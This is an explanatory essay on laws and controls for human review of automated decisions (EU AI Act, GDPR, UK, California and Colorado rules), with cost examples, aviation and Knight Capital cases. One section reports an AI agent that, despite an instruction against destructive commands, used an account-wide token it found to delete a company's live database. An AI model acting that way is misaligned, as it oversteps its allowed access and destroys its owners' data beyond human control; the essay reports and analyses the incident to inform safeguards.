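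For example, prevention might cost the company $10 per customer, while a later fix costs it $6 and takes each customer $8 worth of time to install. A fully liable company would choose the fix, although its total cost, including customers' time, is $14. Lam proposes a minimum security standard combined with liability for only part of the damage. The model leaves out prices and assumes that courts can observe what the company spent, so it does not settle how liable a bank or platform should be. But it suggests a reason to require checks beforehand even where victims receive full compensation, because a platform might otherwise find it cheaper to let owners spend an afternoon proving who they are after a theft.

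### Europe's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, scores people's credit or helps decide who gets public benefits, and AI safety parts in products such as medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override its decisions and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

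Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, most high-risk AI systems must let someone intervene, but nobody has to approve each decision. The exception is identifying people from their faces or other biometric data. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, though some systems are exempt.

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the requirements for an agent depend on what it does. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that issues refunds or writes code usually is not. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If this is right, adding a human reviewer would not make such an agent lawful.

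### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article covers both companies and public bodies. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

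Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives firms an incentive to add a token human. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Having the lender's employee sign the refusal therefore does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

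In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. At present, a lender that could employ loan officers may struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, it could refuse applicants automatically and employ people only to handle objections. The change does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

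Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with a general permission to automate significant decisions, while keeping tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that ministers can define further. The law no longer requires a person to be involved before most decisions are made, but organisations must tell people about an automated decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

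### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulator has made rules for larger businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or healthcare. Under these rules, customers can generally opt out of automation. According to CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

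The rules do not apply if the original decision had enough human involvement. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this means the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This exemption sensibly rewards businesses for doing real review, but it may also tempt them to describe a quick approval as real review.

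California's Senate Bill 1120, signed in 2024, bars state-regulated health plans and insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Software can still sort and approve requests.

Unlike most of the other laws, this one requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. It applies only to refusals, where the insurer's financial interest conflicts most with the patient's. It leaves out many patients because states generally cannot impose such rules on Medicare Advantage plans or on employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

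### Colorado's second law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The governor signed a bill repealing and replacing it only weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential public services.

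Under the law, someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, have authority to override the decision, and "not default to the system output". But the organisation has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law also has broad exemptions. Insurers that follow an earlier Colorado law on algorithms are considered compliant in their insurance business. Most of the newer law does not apply to healthcare organisations covered by HIPAA, a federal privacy law, except when they act as employers. The newer law's definition of a consequential decision excludes fraud-prevention technology, including identity checks.

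The table gives the maximum penalties under all six laws. The Article 14 figure comes from *Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools, and the Colorado figure comes from Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

| Law | When a person can change the result | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is running | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
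| GDPR, Article 22 | Beforehand, or on request under an exception | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Mostly on request afterwards | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | In force since February 2026 |
| California's automated decision rules | Beforehand, or on appeal | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional | Duties begin in January 2027 |
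| California's medical-necessity law | Before a refusal | Fines set by the regulator; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime | In force since January 2025 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | On request afterwards | $20,000 per violation | Due to begin in January 2027 |

A legal challenge by x.AI might delay Colorado's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026).

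These laws mainly protect people from refusals and accusations, so they fit Cigna's batch denials and Michigan's fraud findings better than Instagram's recovery tool, which caused harm by granting a stranger's request. They also do little about an agent that deletes its owner's database, because deleting a database is not a decision about a person. Data security law may cover some of these failures but does not usually require a human reviewer.

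### What officials expected review to cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At an assumed wage of €40 an hour, that would pay for 34 to 55 minutes of a person's time each working day, or 20 to 33 seconds per decision if the system made 100 decisions a day. This could be enough for a system that needs only occasional intervention, but not for someone to read every job application.

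The EU postponed the duties before anyone had to meet them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". This concern is reasonable, because firms would have had to redesign systems without knowing what inspectors would accept. But for the listed uses, the postponement also leaves people without the protection for another 16 months.

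The regulation clarifies a grace period that may last much longer. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. The regulation also softens a general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must now support their employees' learning, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to appoint trained overseers for high-risk systems remains, but takes effect on the later date.

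Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that California's privacy regulator narrowed its rules and cut its estimate of businesses' ten-year costs from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Both figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so they do not show how much of the reduction came from changes to the rules on automated decisions.

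The official estimate of the benefits counts only businesses' gains from less cybercrime, which would average almost $19 billion a year (California Department of Finance, 2024). The regulator could not reliably estimate consumers' gains from better privacy, more control and less discrimination. Removing a protection against bad automated decisions would therefore reduce the estimated costs without changing the measured benefits. Yet the original package was expected to cost only about $1 billion a year, so on the state's own figures it hardly needed cutting to be worthwhile.

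An earlier draft of California's rules covered software that substantially helped a person decide, but the final rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces the person. The digital rights group EPIC (2025) objected that people rely too much on automated advice, so decisions made with help from software need protection too. The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed language about evaluating the need for human involvement from the risk assessment rules, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025).

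Businesses had a fair argument for narrowing the draft rules somewhat. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports fears that the draft would cover spreadsheets and calculators, and that Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution. Requiring paperwork for every spreadsheet would cost a lot and prevent little harm. The regulator could have excluded such tools by name, as Colorado did, while still covering software that recommends whom to hire.

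Colorado's rewrite changed the standard for human review. The 2024 law would have required human review on appeal where "technically feasible", unless delay would harm the consumer. The new standard is whether review is commercially reasonable. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between consumer advocates and people worried about costs, and warnings that technology companies would avoid the state.

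Suppose a lender wrongly refuses one applicant in 20, a $50 review would correct 60% of those errors, and each error costs the applicant $3,000 and the lender $200. On average, a review then prevents $90 of harm to applicants and saves the lender $6. The combined benefit of $96 exceeds the cost of the review, but the lender loses $44 and could call the review commercially unreasonable. The statute does not specify whose gains count. Colorado's attorney general has to adopt rules on human review by January 2027, and those rules could settle the question. If only the lender's gains count, the law will require little review beyond what lenders would have chosen anyway.

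Enforcement will be limited at first. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. Before 2030, a firm that can fix its violation generally gets a warning and 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Customers cannot sue under the new law. A lender that wrongly decides human review is unreasonable may therefore face no penalty until somebody notices and warns it.

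### Whether a mandate produces real review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot reliably provide the required oversight, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. A government can answer a complaint about a bad system by pointing to the official who signs the system's decisions, even if that official rarely changes them.

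The evidence on reviewers' accuracy supports the first part of this argument in many settings but not all. The second part is harder to test, since nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected without a promise of oversight. But doctors signed Cigna's batch refusals too, which illustrates the problem. California already required a qualified professional to make medical-necessity refusals before it passed its AI law. The new law adds detail about what the professional must consider, which may help patients challenge refusals that were signed hastily.

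A mandate that is easy to satisfy can be worse than none. Suppose a law required a person to look at every account recovery request without specifying how. A firm that bears little of the loss from fraud would choose a one-minute check. That check costs more than the fraud it prevents, yet customers might trust the firm more because of it.

Courts can examine whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had taken part in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and applied Article 22 of the GDPR. The drivers had to go to court to establish this, but without that legal right they would have had a much weaker basis for their claim.

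### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes another danger, which is that the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

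In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, whose job was to watch and take over if needed, had been looking at a phone. Months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. US accident investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces.

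Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which reached a settlement with the victim's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator was partly at fault, but Uber had made the job harder by removing the operator's colleague.

Melanie Fink, who studies EU law, uses the term "liability sponge" for a human overseer who takes on responsibility for harm without being able to prevent it. According to HumanXAI (2026), her analysis of Article 14 also points to automation bias and the limits of human attention. Such an overseer could create a perverse financial incentive. If the account recovery firm bore 40% of fraud losses, and a reviewer's signature halved that share because courts and customers blamed the reviewer, the firm would bear only 20%, even if the reviewer prevented no fraud.

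| | Cost to the firm per request | Cost to society per request |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $8.00 | $20.00 |
| One-minute check | $4.84 | $20.20 |
| Four-minute check | $5.60 | $12.00 |

The firm would keep human review but choose the version that does society the most harm, in which it pays for someone to blame. Employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, so a reviewer's signature may not shift much of the legal liability. It is more likely to do so when the reviewer works for an outside contractor, holds a professional licence or could face criminal charges.

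### Training, time and authority

Supporters of oversight laws can reply that Green's critique applies mainly to badly written ones. Colorado's definition would rule out Cigna's 1.2-second signatures if it applied to them, because nobody can consider primary evidence in that time. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, which addresses Elish's concern about people who are held responsible for things they don't control.

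Those duties must also apply to the organisation that causes the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer can add an on-screen warning about overreliance but cannot stop a bank from giving each employee 300 cases a day. The bank could reduce that workload by hiring more people, though it may be unable to redesign a confusing display.

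None of the six laws sets a minimum review time per case. A fixed minimum would be a poor rule anyway, since simple cases need less time than hard ones and a bored reviewer can wait until the time is up. Regulators could instead require firms to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch. Firms would struggle to justify a low catch rate, so they would have to give reviewers the time they needed.

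Green proposes that, before putting an algorithm into use, an agency should have to justify using it, show that the planned human oversight works, and get democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes this as a move from human to institutional oversight. The change would take much of the burden off individual reviewers. It would also be slow and expensive, and an agency could use the extra requirements as an excuse to keep a worse manual process. It makes most sense for high-stakes decisions that an agency will make many thousands of times.

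### One pilot at the controls

Aviation already works roughly this way. Large passenger aircraft have at least two pilots, and one of their main jobs is to check each other. On long flights, airlines carry three or four so that some can rest. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on a plan to fly the A350 with only two pilots on such flights, leaving one alone at the controls for much of the cruise while the other slept.

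In 2018 the bank UBS estimated that airlines could save about $15 billion a year by using a single pilot for the whole flight, which is a more radical change than the Cathay plan. Airlines carried about 4.4 billion passengers that year, so the saving would have been roughly $3.40 per passenger.

By the review rule, removing the second pilot to save $3.40 per passenger might be justified. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure close to those US agencies use, spending that amount is worthwhile if it prevents one death in every 2.9 million passenger trips. Researchers at MIT put the worldwide risk of death in commercial flying at about one in 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022. At that rate, the second pilot would be worth the cost only if flying with one pilot made the risk nearly six times as high. The calculation leaves out the loss of aircraft, deaths on the ground and passengers'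 fear, but it shows that the second pilot is not obviously justified on cost alone.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flights with one pilot at the controls during the cruise could be as safe as flights with two. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, and EASA published the results in 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that single-pilot cruise would be equally safe with current cockpits.

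They worried that a lone pilot might fall ill or doze off unnoticed, and that nobody would be there to catch an ordinary mistake. A resting colleague could be slow and confused just after waking. A toilet break would leave the controls unattended. Better automation does not remove these problems, since a pilot with less to do may become drowsy sooner.

The study left the safety of single-pilot cruising unproven. It did not estimate how many crashes the practice would cause, but airlines need approval before they can change the crew, so the lack of proof was enough to keep the second pilot. A lender in Colorado, by contrast, can remove a reviewer without first showing that its software is as safe. Aviation regulators also have advantages that few others share. Crashes are public, pilots have strong unions, and the people doing the checking are on the plane. EASA is now focusing on "smart cockpit"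 technology that would help two-pilot crews, and anyone who proposes single-pilot flying again will have to show what that equipment can do.

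## Delays, limits and reversals in place of review

A second pilot is there to catch mistakes before they do harm. A firm can also accept that some mistakes will get through and reduce the loss from each one, rather than pay for a higher catch rate in the review rule.

| Control | What it prevents | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Harm from errors that someone notices in time | Time, for every honest customer | Nobody looks during the wait |
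| Spending or volume cap | Very large losses | Large transactions that customers wanted | Thieves spread their thefts over many days or accounts |
| Staged release | A faulty change reaching everyone at once | Slower updates | The fault appears only after the last stage |
| Backup | Permanent loss of data | Storage and practice at restoring it | The same error destroys the copy |
| Automatic shut-off | Further harm once losses pass a threshold | Outages caused by false alarms | Stopping is itself dangerous |
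| Notice through an existing contact | Thefts that the owner can recognise | Messages that people learn to ignore | The thief controls the contact, or the owner has lost it |

### When a delay or a cap is cheaper

Suppose the account in the recovery example holds $20,000 that a thief could withdraw. As before, fraud costs an average of $20 a request, and a $4 review that stops 60% of thieves reduces the total cost to $12 a request.

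The firm could instead wait 24 hours before restoring access and message the phone number and email address it already has. Suppose 70% of owners would see the message in time to stop a theft, and the wait costs honest customers an average of $1. Or the firm could restore access at once but limit withdrawals to $2,000 for the first week, after which owners will have noticed any theft. Suppose one owner in 20 needs more than that and loses $40 because of the limit, an average of $2 a request.

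| | Cost of the control | Remaining fraud | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Four-minute review | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| 24-hour delay with notice | $1 | $6 | $7 |
| $2,000 cap | $2 | $2 | $4 |

Once the cap is in place, a review that costs $4 would prevent only $1.20 of fraud, so the firm should stop reviewing. This holds even if the reviewers are good at their jobs.

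The result depends on the customers, though. If only 30% of owners saw the message in time, the remaining fraud would cost $14, and the delay would be worse than review even if waiting cost nothing. A longer wait may not help. Waiting seven days at $1 a day might let 95% of owners respond, but the total cost would be $8. On business accounts, half the owners might need more than $2,000 in a week. If the cap cost $40 for each of them, the total would be $22, more than with no control at all.

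A withdrawal limit on each account also does not restrict the number of thefts. A thief who gained control of 500 accounts could still withdraw $1 million, so the firm would also need to limit total withdrawals across recently recovered accounts.

A firm that bears a tenth of the fraud losses still loses money on review, but the cap saves it $1.80 a request, and the only downside may be a few annoyed customers. Firms that would never pay for reviewers can therefore still keep limits. But the same firm may impose long delays too readily, since its customers do the waiting.

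### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Limits matter most when software acts faster than people can follow. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, made an error that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains the error.

Knight had installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. A technician failed to install it on one of eight servers, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. The new code reused the old function's on switch, so orders for the new programme started the old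 function on the eighth server, which kept trading because it no longer checked whether an order was complete.

In 45 minutes, the software turned 212 small customer orders into trades of more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Together, these positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

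Knight had some of the controls in the first table, but they had gaps. It installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, which revealed no problem because the orders that set off the old function did not arrive until 1 August. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the account would have exceeded that limit in about a second, but exceeding it did not stop trading.

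Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version is safe. In this case, trying to undo the change made matters worse, because staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running the old function too.

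Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, a shut-off would have limited the loss to about $140,000 if it had worked the moment the account reached $2 million, or to about $10 million if it had taken a minute.

Human review could also have helped if Knight had used it earlier, because someone could easily have compared eight servers, while nobody could have reviewed millions of orders. The SEC found that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode. If the check cost $100, it was worth making even if it lowered the chance of a $460 million loss by only one in 4.6 million.

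Knight bore most of the financial harm itself, so its missing controls cannot be explained by losses falling mainly on others. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading, but it fixed only that particular problem.

### Why trading relies on automatic limits

If a trader had needed 30 seconds to notice Knight's error and stop the system, about $74 million of unwanted positions would have built up. The SEC's market access rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), already required automatic limits for this kind of trading. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them.

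These brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The official text on GovInfo also requires that surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately. At least once a year, each broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Under the rule, software blocks the orders, while people set the limits, investigate problems and are accountable for the result.

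The rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, largely by listing the existing controls and confirming that each worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC found was not the same as certifying that its controls complied. Firms can treat a requirement for automatic limits as a formality, as they can a requirement for human review.

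Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their limits.

### A 48-hour undo for a deleted database

In April 2026, an AI agent erased PocketOS's live database through the only deletion route that had no delay. The agent had run into a login problem during a routine task in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless asked, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. A written instruction is therefore a poor substitute for a control that the agent cannot bypass.

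The hosting company, Railway, published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that worked for the whole account, and deleted PocketOS's volume with one command. Deleting it from Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that scripts and agents use deleted it immediately. The command also made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable. Railway had separate offsite copies for disasters, and says it recovered all the data.

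The backup limited the harm but did not prevent the 30-hour outage, and a backup is of little use to customers who cannot get anyone to restore it. Less than two weeks earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface and asked whether Railway had a copy. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. It is unclear why PocketOS got a different answer, though its founder's widely read post about the loss may have helped.

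An approval step might have prevented the deletion if the agent could not approve its own request. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Railway already required an administrator for destructive changes made in the dashboard, and the administrator had to pass a second login check if the account had one. But people can approve a dangerous command by habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did. A delay gives them a chance to undo that mistake.

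Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours. Railway's system emails the administrators and deletes the data only if nobody cancels. Administrators who don't read their email over a long weekend could still miss the deadline. The delay also causes some confusion, though this is a minor problem compared with another outage like PocketOS's. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon mistook volumes awaiting deletion for failed deletions and kept repeating the command.

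Knight and Railway had similar gaps in their safeguards. Knight checked orders before they reached the software that sent them to the market, but didn't adequately check what that software sent out. Railway protected its dashboard but not its programming interface. A limit has to cover every route to an action, ideally at the last point before the action takes effect.

### Holding a suspicious payment

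British banks gained more time to hold suspicious payments in October 2024, the month in which they had to start repaying more scam victims. According to the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank can hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order if, by the end of the first business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment is not enough by itself. The bank generally has to tell the customer why it is holding the money, and it must release the payment as soon as its enquiries show that it should.

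A hold on a payment gives people time to investigate, so it supports human review more than it replaces it. Like keeping an option open, it helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. The FCA says banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach by phone or in a branch. Some firms pointed out that a victim who trusts the scammer may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank, and the guidance confirms that staff can try to talk customers out of paying.

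There is little data on how banks use the power because firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures. One firm said it held more payments after the repayment rule began, then resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. The financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays. The FCA expects banks to record the reason, length, value and outcome of each hold, and planned to consult on a permanent system for monitoring holds. Those records could show how many honest customers face delays for each scam that banks stop.

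A bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from a hold, such as a late-payment fee, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. It would probably owe very little to a buyer who lost a house because it held their deposit, so this duty does little to discourage needless holds.

A US House bill introduced by Representative Young Kim would give banks a similar power, letting them place extended holds on suspicious checks and wire transfers (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks*, 2026).

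### Harm that cannot be reversed

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that an agent's operator can restore a code repository but cannot take back a message the agent has sent. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action. Developers may have recovery tools they do not describe, and the sample was not representative, so the study cannot establish how common such tools are.

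Restoring a backup can recover deleted medical records, but it doesn't undo a leak. A firm could cap how many records an agent may export in an hour, which would protect most patients but not the first few whose records are exported. Delay itself harms someone who needs urgent treatment, so a waiting period protects that patient only if the insurer pays for care while it decides. A later payment cannot reverse a death, and an automatic shut-off can kill a patient if it stops a life-support machine.

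Someone also has to judge the exceptions. In the cap example, 1,000 requests include 50 from honest owners who need more than $2,000 and one from a thief who also asks for more. If the firm gives each of these 51 requests a four-minute check that stops 60% of thieves, allowing exceptions is worthwhile only if the cap would otherwise cost the honest owners at least $148 each on average. A 40-minute check that stopped 95% of thieves would lower that figure to $59. The firm would still need skilled reviewers, but checking 51 requests for 40 minutes each would take about half as much staff time as checking all 1,000 for four minutes each.
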